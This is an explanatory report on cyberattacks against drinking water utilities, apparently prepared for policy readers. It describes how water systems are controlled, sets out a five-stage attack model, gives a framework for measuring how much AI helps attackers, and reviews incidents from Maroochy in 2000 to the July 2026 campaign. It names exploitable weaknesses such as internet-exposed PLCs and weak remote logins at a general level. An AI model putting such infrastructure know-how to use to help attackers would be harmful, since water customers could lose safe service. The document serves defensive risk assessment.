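# AI assistance and cyberattacks on drinking water systems

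## How water systems are controlled and what lowering the barrier would mean

A drinking water system takes water from a river, lake or well, makes it safe to drink and delivers it through pipes. Computers run much of this process, and someone who gains control of them may be able to stop a pump or change how a plant treats its water. Criminals, political activists and groups tied to foreign governments have all broken into water utilities. AI models can now write software, explain unfamiliar equipment and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, so governments, security companies and AI developers want to know whether, and by how much, these models lower the barrier to such attacks. That barrier consists of the skill, time, money and access to the target that an attacker needs.

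Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, where utilities vary widely in size. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) counts nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. About 81 per cent of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, but together these small systems supply only 7.3 per cent of customers. An attack that cut off millions of people would have to reach some of the relatively few large systems.

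### From source to tap

How much treatment water needs depends on where it comes from. Groundwater has already filtered through soil and rock, and many small towns that use it add little more than a disinfectant, according to *A Drop of Knowledge* (2011), the Rural Community Assistance Partnership's guide for local water board members. Rivers and lakes carry more dirt and microbes, so a plant that draws on them adds chemicals that make fine particles clump together, lets the clumps settle, filters the water and then disinfects it.

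Storage and distribution follow treatment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017). Pumps push the water into large buried mains and up into tanks or towers. Households use the most water in the mid-morning and early evening, when the tanks drain, and the pumps refill them overnight. Hilly districts need extra pumping stations to keep the pressure up, and a long network may need another dose of disinfectant partway through.

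### Where the computers sit

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Information technology (IT) covers the utility's office systems, such as email, billing and customer records. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on or off, compares the reading with a target that staff have chosen. The PLC starts the pump if the level is too low and stops it once the tank has filled. Similar loops can adjust pressure in the mains and add treatment chemicals.

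Staff monitor and adjust all this on a screen called an operator display. Larger utilities often have software that gathers readings from scattered sites into one control room. In some smaller installations, a PLC runs its part of the process with hardly any human involvement. The display matters for security because staff rely on it to understand and control the plant. NIST's list of possible incidents includes false readings that hide an unauthorised change or lead operators to take the wrong action.

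Small towns connect this equipment to the internet mostly because of distance. Wells, tanks and pumping stations can lie miles apart, and in some areas a single operator runs several small systems, according to officials cited in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Without remote access, every adjustment or alarm can require a drive. Contractors also use remote access to maintain and update equipment that the town's own staff may not know how to service.

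In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO testimony to Congress, Hinchman (2026) describes control systems that were once separate from the internet and from office computers but now connect to both. These connections give intruders a path in from outside. Some equipment is internet-exposed, meaning anyone can reach it directly from the public internet. Other equipment sits behind the office network, and an intruder who gets into that network can sometimes reach the plant if the utility has not separated the two properly.

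Some operators choose to do without such technology. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, a report for the broadcaster NPR, quotes Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who has deliberately kept it out of the wastewater system he works on. He thinks keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. His approach is harder to follow for an operator who looks after four towns.

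### Physical buffers

Water utilities prepare for storms, burst mains and worn-out pumps, and these preparations also limit what a cyberattack can do.

The most obvious safeguard is stored water. A full tank keeps the taps running while staff repair whatever has stopped, as Braham, Minnesota, found in July 2026. But reserves vary widely. Many small systems that rely on wells have only a pressure tank, which steadies the pressure but holds very little water, and RCAP warns that their customers can lose water within minutes of a pump failure. The smallest communities may therefore have the least time to react.

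Utilities can also fall back on manual operation, running pumps and treatment by hand when automatic control fails or staff no longer trust it. Wright (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony to Congress from a programme manager at Idaho National Laboratory, credits manual operation with much of the sector's success in limiting the damage from past attacks, and treats it as one of the few advantages of old equipment. Wright also says it has saved lives, but cites no case. Utilities may lose this ability as they modernise, because a new plant may have no hand controls for some functions, or the last person who knew how to use them may have retired. Wright recommends an exercise called a "Day without Automation", in which a utility assesses whether it could keep operating if its digital systems became unreliable. Even where manual operation is possible, someone has to travel to the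 site, and people react more slowly than automatic controls.

Gauges and alarms that work independently of the computers also help, because an operator can check the screen against them. A mechanical pressure gauge still shows the pressure even when the display is wrong. Some devices also act without a computer, such as a relief valve that opens when pressure climbs too high, regardless of what a PLC has commanded. These protections depend on being truly independent, and NIST cautions that some plants combine their control and safety functions, so a sophisticated attacker who compromised one might reach the other.

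Finally, operators test water samples from several points in treatment and in the pipe network for bacteria, remaining disinfectant and much else. A sample collected by hand doesn't depend on the operator display, but it describes the water only at the moment of collection, so harmful water could pass between samples. Automatic analysers fill those gaps by measuring continuously, but if their readings travel through the plant's control system, an intruder there might be able to falsify them.

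These buffers give staff time and a second check, but they don't keep an intruder out. How much time and checking they provide depends on the town.

### Four outcomes that reports run together

A headline about a hacked water system can refer to any of four things. An intruder may have stolen office data, such as billing records. Staff may have lost control, meaning they could no longer see or direct some of the equipment. Service may have been interrupted, leaving customers with no water, too little pressure or water they could not safely use. Or the attack may have harmed people.

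The Congressional Research Service separates attacks that expose customer or business data from attacks that manipulate OT, a distinction most specialists would accept. The difference between breaching a treatment plant and harming people is easier to overlook. An intruder in a plant still has to change something that matters, and the change then has to get past the hand controls, the independent alarms and the water tests. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, drew a fair contrast but left out these steps when he told McLaughlin that a billing breach costs money, whereas "breach a treatment plant and people get sick". Chris Hughes, who helps run the water system in Cavendish, Vermont, said in the same report that poisoning water remotely might be difficult. GAO says an attack on automated treatment *could* lead to unsafe levels of bacteria or chemicals. That possibility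 justifies precautions, but it isn't evidence that such an attack has injured anyone.

The four outcomes also do not always occur in order. Hinchman recounts that ransomware, which locks data or systems until the victim pays, has led utilities to run equipment by hand temporarily. Customers may also lose water because staff noticed something odd and sensibly took a plant offline to inspect it. A boil-water notice shows that officials doubted the water's safety, not that anyone drank contaminated water.

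### Five stages of an attack

An attack that aims at the water supply itself, as opposed to the office files, goes through five broad stages.

1. **Finding a target:** the attacker picks out a utility or a device that looks reachable.
2. **Getting in:** the attacker gains access to the office network or directly to OT.
3. **Understanding the plant:** the attacker works out what the equipment does and which parts of it matter.
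4. **Causing an effect:** the attacker stops or alters something in the physical process.
5. **Surviving the response:** the effect lasts long enough to matter even though operators notice it and act.

Researchers often divide attacks into more stages. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks from the steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into fourteen tactics. For water, five stages are enough to show two things that a general account of hacking can miss. The attacker has to understand the plant, which is different from understanding computers, and at the end must contend with its operators, when tanks and valves matter as much as software. Someone stealing billing records can stop after the second stage, without having to do either.

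### Measuring what AI adds

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with AI}) - P(\text{success without AI})$$

Here *P* is a probability, and both terms refer to the same attacker, target and aim. In an invented example, if a group has a 2 per cent chance of interrupting a town's water supply without a model's help and a 5 per cent chance with it, the uplift is 3 percentage points. "Success" has to mean one specific outcome, because a model might raise the group's chance of stealing billing records by 30 percentage points without raising its chance of cutting off the water.

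Other writers define the word differently. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, which gives a ratio of 2.5 in the example. If someone had no chance of success before and has some chance now, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning in its own right. But ratios can mislead when the starting chance is tiny. A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent is a tenfold gain, while a rise from 40 to 49 per cent is a gain of less than a quarter, yet over a thousand attempts the first adds nine successes and the second adds ninety. Subtracting the old rate from the new one shows how many successes are added per attempt.

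*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, although a tool's measured effect can be zero or negative. The subtraction above allows for both results. A model that gives a confident but wrong description of a piece of equipment could leave an attacker worse off than a manual would have.

AI could help an attacker in at least three ways, by increasing their skill, their speed or the number of attempts they can make. More skill lets the attacker do something previously out of reach, or do it more reliably. More speed may matter a lot if operators would otherwise notice the attack before it was finished, but hardly at all if the attacker has months to spare. More attempts can raise the chance of success somewhere even if no single attempt is more likely to work. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent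 chance, ten attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 63 per cent. (Real attempts are seldom independent, since many utilities use the same equipment and a method that fails at one may fail at all of them.) A figure for uplift should therefore state whether it is per attempt or per attacker over some period.

Murray and colleagues split risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", a larger number of attacks "volume uplift" and an ability to take on bigger or better defended victims "target uplift". In their models, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. These results are estimates rather than measurements. Nine human specialists judged the effect of AI in only one of the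 attack scenarios, and the researchers had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates at scale. The human specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The result of the subtraction depends on what the attacker could do without AI. That attacker still has a search engine, published manuals and other people's software. GAO noted in 2024 that breaking into office IT no longer takes great skill because attack tools are publicly available. Comparing someone who has a model with someone who has nothing would credit AI with the help these resources already provide. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that a model's capabilities count as dangerous only if access to them significantly raises the risk above what was attainable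 without that access, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) called this increase "marginal risk". Developers have adopted the same principle. One company's safety rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set the threshold for cyberattacks at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Vaccaro and colleagues would likewise let the group without AI in an experiment keep its web search and documentation.

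Uplift can be small because the model is little help, or because the target is so poorly defended that attackers do not need help. In the second case, the town is in danger with or without AI, so low uplift does not mean it is safe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating the harm that would occur without AI separately from the harm that AI adds. For water systems, the first estimate has to start from what intruders managed before they had capable models.

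## Recorded intrusions into water utilities before 2026

Few attacks on water utilities before 2026 left a public record detailed enough to study. These cases differ a good deal in who attacked, what went wrong and how strong the evidence is for either. The oldest well-known case has the strongest evidence because it ended in a criminal trial.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and pumping stations dropped out of contact. The control system was new, so staff blamed faulty installation. Hunter Watertech, the contractor that had installed it, reinstalled the software and checked everything, but settings at the pumping stations kept changing.

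The cause was Vitek Boden, who had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years. He had resigned in December 1999, and the council had then turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he drove around the district with stolen radio equipment and a computer, sending commands to the pumps at least 46 times. The system had no security defences and accepted his commands as genuine. It also kept no log, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), so engineers had to add one before they could see what was happening. On 16 March they concluded that a person was causing the faults, but they didn't yet know who, and the attacks continued.

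Workers went out to run the pumps by hand, but later that month about 800,000 litres of raw sewage still escaped, polluting more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and running into a tidal canal. Marine life died and residents endured the stench. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, shortly after another intrusion, and found the equipment inside. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Faults did not return to their normal level until October, by far the slowest recovery among the well-documented cases.

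Of the four outcomes, only loss of control clearly applies. Nobody's drinking water was at stake, and the damage fell mainly on a creek.

The attribution to Boden is as firm as any in this field. Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* reports that the case for charging him looked weak until investigators examined what he had in the car. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Queensland Judgments, a case-law service, records that an appeal court set aside six of his convictions in 2002 but left the sentence unchanged, and that Australia's High Court refused him a further appeal in 2003.

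A later insider case shows how little evidence there can be of an attack's effects when nothing spills. A former employee of a Kansas water district pleaded guilty in 2021 to tampering remotely with the processes that clean and disinfect the water. According to Hinchman's team at GAO, he used a login the district had not cancelled when he left. A customer service specialist at the utility said the attack had no impact on customers' drinking water. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Kansas Water Utility* (2025) suggests only that some systems may have been out of action until staff restarted them.

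### Oldsmar, 2021

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had used the operator display to raise the dose of a treatment chemical to a dangerous level. The operator immediately restored the original dose. Earlier that day an employee had reportedly noticed a remote login but was not concerned, because colleagues often connected that way.

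In its notice *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced an "unlawful computer software intrusion". Newspapers and broadcasters reported that hackers had tried to poison a town, although officials had said at the press conference announcing the intrusion that other safeguards would have prevented any real harm. According to a federal report quoted by Good Morning America (2021), the intruders "likely" got in by exploiting weak security around the plant's remote access software.

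Two years later, Al Braithwaite, who had been city manager during the incident and had taken part in the first press conference, gave a different account. He called the incident a "non-event" that staff resolved in two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports that he attributed it to an employee who had clicked the wrong buttons and then alerted his superiors. He also said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access.

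CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports a more cautious statement from the FBI, which told the publication it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Somebody may still have broken in, and the sheriff's office said its case was still open. But WaterISAC, a clearing house for security information in the water sector, had suggested early on that an authorised user might have mistyped a small adjustment.

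Oldsmar therefore can't count as a confirmed attack. If there was an intruder, nobody has identified them, and the outcome was a loss of control lasting minutes. Otherwise, none of the four outcomes occurred.

The case had already shaped policy by the time the doubts came out. The head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cited it to Congress in support of a $1 billion grant programme. An EPA official mentioned it in March 2023 when announcing new cybersecurity requirements for water systems, which the agency withdrew seven months later after legal challenges. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC argued that the weaknesses investigators found at the plant were real and common in the sector, whatever had happened on the day. That is a fair defence of the policies, but it doesn't settle whether the case should be counted as an attack.

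### Aliquippa and the campaign of 2023

On 25 November 2023, an alarm alerted the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania, to trouble at a booster station that maintains water pressure in two townships. Intruders had disabled the station's programmable logic controller (PLC) and left a message on its display that Israeli-made equipment was a legitimate target.

The Aliquippa water authority, which serves more than 6,600 customers, lost control of one booster station, but crews regained it almost at once by switching to manual operation. Pumping at the station stopped for a time, according to WHYY's *Pa. water authority one of several organizations breached by Iran-affiliated hackers*, but Fortune (2024) reported that customers noticed nothing. The authority's chairman, Matthew Mottes, told a local news site that the intruders had not reached the treatment plant, according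 to WaterWorld's *Aliquippa, Pennsylvania suffers cyberattack on booster station PLC*. The press accounts give no date for the station's return to automatic operation.

Aliquippa was one of many victims. CISA published the advisory *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* with the FBI and other agencies in 2023 and updated it in December 2024. The updated advisory counts at least 75 devices compromised in the United States between November 2023 and January 2024, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. The attacks probably came in four waves. The devices all came from one Israeli manufacturer, were exposed to the internet and had little or no login protection.

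The intruders targeted a brand of equipment, and the towns they hit were those that happened to own it. WaterISAC (2023) told its members that exposed devices of this kind were "exceedingly trivial" to discover, and urged them to stop assuming that a small utility is too obscure to attack.

At first the campaign looked like vandalism with a political slogan. The update a year later reported that the intruders had also stopped the devices from doing their normal work and made it harder for staff to reconnect and repair them remotely. They had adapted this tampering to different models, which required some knowledge of the equipment but not of any particular plant. CISA and its partners warned that such access could lead to "more profound" physical effects, depending on how a device was set up, but the advisory does not report any such effects.

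American, Israeli, British and Canadian agencies attribute the campaign to people affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces, who called themselves CyberAv3ngers. This attribution is fairly strong because agencies from four countries signed it, although no court has tested it. Iranian-affiliated intruders returned to American water systems in 2026.

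### Muleshoe, 2024

Officials in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people, learned on 18 January 2024 that a water tank was overflowing and discovered the hack only when they investigated, according to Government Technology's *Russian-Backed Hacking Group Linked to Texas Cyber Attack*. The intruders had entered through a remote login to the software that operators use to control the tank.

The Dallas Express reported that the tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes before staff disconnected the system and took over by hand, but a letter from the Office of Rep. Fallon, a Texas congressman, says that tens of thousands of gallons flowed out "within two hours". Either way, the town lost control of a tank and wasted water but kept its supply. The city manager, Ramon Sanchez, said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that the attack had not affected disinfection and that the public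 had never been in danger.

A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) posted a video that appeared to show its members changing the settings. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, saw links between the group and Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. But Mandiant said it could not independently verify the hack or its connection to Sandworm, SC Media reported. The congressman omitted this caveat from his letter and wrote that Mandiant had attributed the hack to Sandworm.

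The Justice Department announced an indictment in December 2025 alleging that the GRU founded, funded and directed CARR, and that the group's attacks on public drinking water systems in several states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of water. CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them juveniles. The defendant, a Ukrainian woman accused of supporting the group, pleaded not guilty, so these claims remain allegations.

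Reports of this case tend to merge the finding that CARR broke in with the finding that the Russian state directed the intrusion. The first rests on CARR's video and the city's confirmation that there had been a hack. The second is harder to establish. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatches from the front lines of Russia-linked cyberattacks on Europe* points out that "Russia-backed" can cover people whom officials task or bribe, and others who have nothing to do with the government. A forecast of who will attack next depends on the attackers' ties to the state, though a utility's defences may not.

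### Denmark and Spain

The Danish case disrupted service more than any of the American ones. In December 2024 an intruder changed the water pressure at the Tureby Alkestrup Waterworks, which serves several villages south of Copenhagen, and a pipe burst. About 50 households lost water for around seven hours and about 450 for an hour, according to NewsNation's *Denmark blames Russia for cyberattacks on water utility*. The weakness was again a poorly protected remote login.

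Denmark blamed the Tureby intrusion on Z-Pentest, a group it says has links to the Russian state. American prosecutors treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR in their indictment, so the same people may have carried out the Muleshoe and Tureby intrusions.

Evidence from Spain is less detailed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes more than 40 attacks that Spanish police tied to one cell. The cell's targets included municipal water pumping stations and industrial refrigeration plants, and the damage exceeded $100,000. Owners of other businesses hit in the same period, including two wineries and a factory, at first mistook the failures for technical glitches. The summary does not describe what happened at any individual pumping station, so the Spanish water attacks cannot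 be assigned to one of the four outcomes.

### How much skill the intruders needed

Boden's attack required detailed knowledge of the system. Witnesses at his trial said that the intruder probably knew it in more detail than even the council's technical staff. He used that knowledge to keep disrupting the pumps for weeks while engineers were looking for him. He had already completed the third of the five stages of an attack, understanding the plant, through his old job.

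The groups active since 2023 mostly seem to have skipped that stage. A joint advisory from 26 agencies in the United States and allied countries, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, says the pro-Russian groups have "limited capabilities, frequently misunderstanding the processes they aim to disrupt". The groups found devices open to the internet, got in and changed what they could see. A tank overflowed in one town and a pipe burst in another, and it isn't clear that the intruders could have predicted either result.

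Unskilled attackers can still cause serious harm. Acumen Cyber, a British security company cited in The New Voice of Ukraine, argues that these groups are more likely to cause a catastrophic accident because they are reckless and incompetent. An incident outside the water sector gives this some support. The Justice Department says that a CARR attack on a meat plant in Los Angeles in November 2024 triggered an ammonia leak. At water utilities, the buffers described earlier have so far contained these groups' mistakes. An alarm and a manual takeover were enough at Aliquippa, and at Muleshoe staff could disconnect the system and run the tank themselves.

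### How often they caused harm

Leaving Oldsmar aside, the utilities at Maroochy, Aliquippa, Muleshoe and Tureby all lost control of some equipment. Customers lost their water only at Tureby. No account of these four attacks reports any injury or illness.

A record without injuries is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that none of the 34 water and wastewater devices in the 2023 campaign led to an injury, and treat each as an independent trial. Zero injuries in 34 trials would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent:

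$$1 - 0.05^{1/34} \approx 0.084$$

One group attacked one brand of device in much the same way each time, so the trials were not independent and the real uncertainty is wider. More importantly, the campaign's visible aim was to spread a political message, so its results are weak evidence of what would happen if someone with the same access set out to hurt people.

Attacks on control systems are only some of the recorded intrusions. In 2021 CISA reported five attacks on water authorities over the previous two years. Four were ransomware attacks by criminals seeking money, and a former employee carried out the fifth.

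These cases set a high baseline for loss of control. Intruders with modest skills had already taken over dozens of exposed devices in about two months, so an attacker who uses a model to enter another such device and stop a pump has done nothing new. Deliberately making a town's water unsafe is different. No confirmed case here shows an outsider managing it, so even one success with a model's help would be a large change. (Chatbots were widely available by late 2023, so the later cases are not certain to be free of AI. Maroochy, Kansas and Oldsmar all came before them.)

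### What incident records miss

No one knows how many intrusions there have been. When GAO reported in August 2024, the United States was still developing national rules on reporting cyber incidents. Researchers have had to work with what victims and governments chose to disclose. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) selected and analysed just fifteen malicious incidents. *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, quotes a consultant who says that hackers altered chemical doses at an American utility in 2016, but the authorities never named the utility. If the account is right, the incident may be more serious than anything at Oldsmar, but outsiders can hardly check it.

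Utilities can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. Staff at Maroochy spent weeks looking for an installation fault before they suspected an intrusion. Intruders spent nine months in the systems of SunWater, a Queensland water supplier, before anyone detected them, according to the Australian Water Association.

Careful intruders are probably missing from the record more often than clumsy ones, because an overflowing tank or a slogan on a screen attracts attention, while an intrusion that changes nothing may never be noticed. GAO describes one such careful group, Volt Typhoon, which US agencies say works for the Chinese state. It broke into the IT systems of organisations in the water sector and elsewhere, apparently to prepare for a future crisis. Federal officials were highly confident that it could move from there into OT and disrupt the water supply. The known disruptions may therefore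 make attackers as a whole look less skilled than they are, because the most skilled had reasons to avoid detection.

Groups seeking publicity distort the record in the other direction by exaggerating their attacks. CyberAv3ngers claimed several attacks on Israeli infrastructure that never happened. CARR has claimed hundreds of attacks worldwide, and the Texas television station KVIA lists Muleshoe among them. Dan Black, an analyst at Mandiant, told CNN (2024) that CARR's members "want to make it look like they're doing more than they're doing". A count based on such groups' posts would therefore be too high, but ignoring the posts would also be a mistake, since the Muleshoe video showed an attack that the city confirmed.

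Early accounts also need checking against later ones, even when officials wrote them. Later accounts described a smaller incident at Oldsmar and a larger campaign in 2023. Accounts of older cases contain errors too. The Australian Water Association puts the Maroochy spill at "millions of litres", several times the figure in the detailed case studies. Abrams and Weiss first say that a policeman caught Boden by coincidence during a traffic stop, but in their fuller account, drawn from the court case, they write that he was already under surveillance.

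## The 2026 campaign against American water systems

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. From at least March, intruders disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American water utilities, energy companies and local government bodies. In the last week of July, attackers hit dozens of water systems. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall so many targets "at once with operational impact". Capable AI models were widely available by then, and some reporters and security executives have tied the attacks to AI.

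### From the first warning to a national count

On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies issued a national warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They attributed the disruptions to a group affiliated with Iran that was reaching internet-exposed devices, and reported that a few victims had suffered operational disruption and financial loss. They thought the war had probably caused an escalation, but the group seems to have been active well before the war, because the FBI traced some of the internet addresses it used back to January 2025.

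The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July to report that the group was now targeting equipment from at least two more manufacturers. It had also altered the programs on some PLCs to disable alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operator. At one unnamed victim, the altered program overrode instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Gauges and relief valves that work independently of the computers are intended for this situation.

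Four days later, on Sunday 26 July, the attacks in Minnesota began, and by the end of Monday they had reached more than 30 municipal water systems. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published on 30 July, reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. On 1 August Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, and an official said all nine were operating safely, according to KXXV's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

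Later reports raised the number of states to at least twelve. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), published on 27 August, names six of them: Minnesota, Michigan, South Dakota, Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), published the same day, still gives the figure as at least seven. The two figures are compatible because seven is a minimum from the FBI's first four days of reports. CISA has not published a full list.

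### What "over 100 systems" means

CISA released the first national figure in guidance issued on 21 August, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026). The agency had observed "malicious cyber activity targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*.

CISA's figure counts the systems that hackers targeted, which may include some they failed to get into. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) notes that the figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, how many separate utilities were involved or whether one attacker was responsible. Water engineers usually use "system" to mean a whole utility, but security analysts may use it for a single computer or device. One city can own several devices, so the number of utilities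 may be well below 100.

Other outlets strengthened the claim as they repeated it. SecureWorld's headline referred to utilities instead of systems, and the headline of CPO Magazine's *CISA* changed "targeted" to "affected". By 4 September, Greig (2026) was describing Iran as "breaching more than 100 different entities" in *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*. None of these articles offers evidence for the stronger wording.

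Minnesota's count of more than 30 systems is firmer because the state had confirmed malicious activity in each system's technology. But the state's IT agency warned that every community on the list had not necessarily lost service (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

CISA's figure does not show that attackers have sped up since the 2023 campaign, when intruders compromised at least 75 devices in about two months. The 2023 figure counts successful intrusions across several sectors, while CISA's counts targets in one sector. If each of the 100 targets had been a different community water system, the attackers would have targeted only about 0.2 per cent of the country's 49,500. That small share does not mean the other systems are secure. The attackers seem to have chosen whatever they could reach, and a utility they never tried may not be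 able to keep them out.

The way contractors set up utilities' networks helps explain how attackers could breach so many utilities within days. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, so a method that worked on one customer might work on others. CISA (2026) also warned on 30 July that contractors sometimes install mobile-network connections that the utility never records, so it advised even large, well-run utilities to check for connections they did not know about.

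### Braham

The best-documented case is Braham, a city of about 1,700 people some 70 miles north of Minneapolis. Early on Monday 27 July, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. A pump can stop for many reasons besides an attack. Staff concluded that someone had attacked the plant only after they learned that at least four other Minnesota communities had similar trouble, according to the mayor's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). If Braham had been the only town hit, its staff might have looked for a mechanical fault for much longer, as the engineers at Maroochy did.

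The accounts differ slightly on how the plant stopped. The city told reporters that the attackers had shut down the operating controls, which shut down the well and the treatment plant. McLaughlin writes that crews took the plant offline while they investigated the pump. Both may be true, if the attack stopped the pump and staff then isolated everything else as a precaution.

Either way, for a time the city had only the water already in its water tower. It asked residents to use less, and the taps kept running.

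How long this lasted depends on who is telling it:

- The mayor, Nate George, wrote that the plant was running again after about 90 minutes, once city crews had cut off the hacked system and loaded a backup.
- McLaughlin reports that workers needed "a couple of hours" to restore the flow after they took manual control of the pump.
- Stengle and Tucker write that the city asked people to limit their water use for "a few hours".

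The three accounts probably cover different periods. A city might well keep asking people to save water after the plant restarts, while the tower refills. The accounts include only when staff found that the pump had stopped or how long the recovery took, not when the pump stopped, so the plant may have been idle for longer than any of the figures.

In a statement, the mayor credits a backup, while McLaughlin credits manual operation. This disagreement matters more than the extra half-hour because a town has to prepare for the two methods differently. Keeping a clean copy of the settings doesn't preserve the ability to run a pump by hand. The crew may have used both methods, running the pump by hand first and reloading the controls afterwards.

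Braham's residents were also lucky to have a water tower. In a town with only a pressure tank, the same attack would have left people without water even if staff had responded just as quickly.

The attack on Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 on the edge of Minneapolis, shows how much the effect depends on what a device does. Attackers knocked out several of the city's PLCs, which track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms. Officials said that the PLCs' communications were working again by Tuesday afternoon, that crews had kept the system running throughout, and that water levels and quality were unaffected. Plymouth's staff may have lost their remote readings for longer than Braham lost its plant, but the city never had to ask anyone to save water.

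### Pressure loss, flooding and boil-water notices

Some utilities elsewhere fared worse. The FBI and EPA received reports of lost pressure and flooding but did not identify the places. Low pressure is a health concern even if nobody has touched the treatment process, because untreated groundwater can seep into cracked pipes when there is too little pressure to keep it out. If officials cannot rule that out, they tell people to boil their water.

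McLaughlin reports that Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water advisory after a pumping station failed overnight. Maple Plain, Minnesota, declared a short state of emergency, and there were outages in New Jersey and Michigan. CISA said some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

No public account describes confirmed contamination. The New York Times reported that there were no indications of unsafe water in Minnesota, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). Nearly a month later, eSecurity Planet reported no confirmed "widespread" contamination. That wording does not rule out local contamination, but neither the article nor any agency has reported a case.

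SecureWorld repeats CISA's statement that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and describes them as "largely reconnaissance-and-access attempts". That description is hard to reconcile with the flooding and the lost pressure. Whether the disruption was significant depends on the standard used. No large city lost its water, but households in Clayton County that had to boil their drinking water did lose normal service. An unknown number of utilities lost control of equipment and a few had their service interrupted, but none of the reports mentions an injury or illness.

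According to the FBI and EPA notice, at least one organisation found that someone had altered the programs on its PLCs at several sites. Operators notice a lockout at once because the screen goes blank or the login fails, but they may not notice an altered program until the equipment malfunctions. If they then restore service from a backup that the intruder has also changed, they reintroduce the problem. The two agencies therefore told utilities to check their backups before using them.

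### Who was responsible

The government has formally attributed the intrusions described in its April and July advisories to an Iranian-affiliated group. It has not formally attributed the wave that began on 26 July to that group, though many articles apply the earlier attribution to it.

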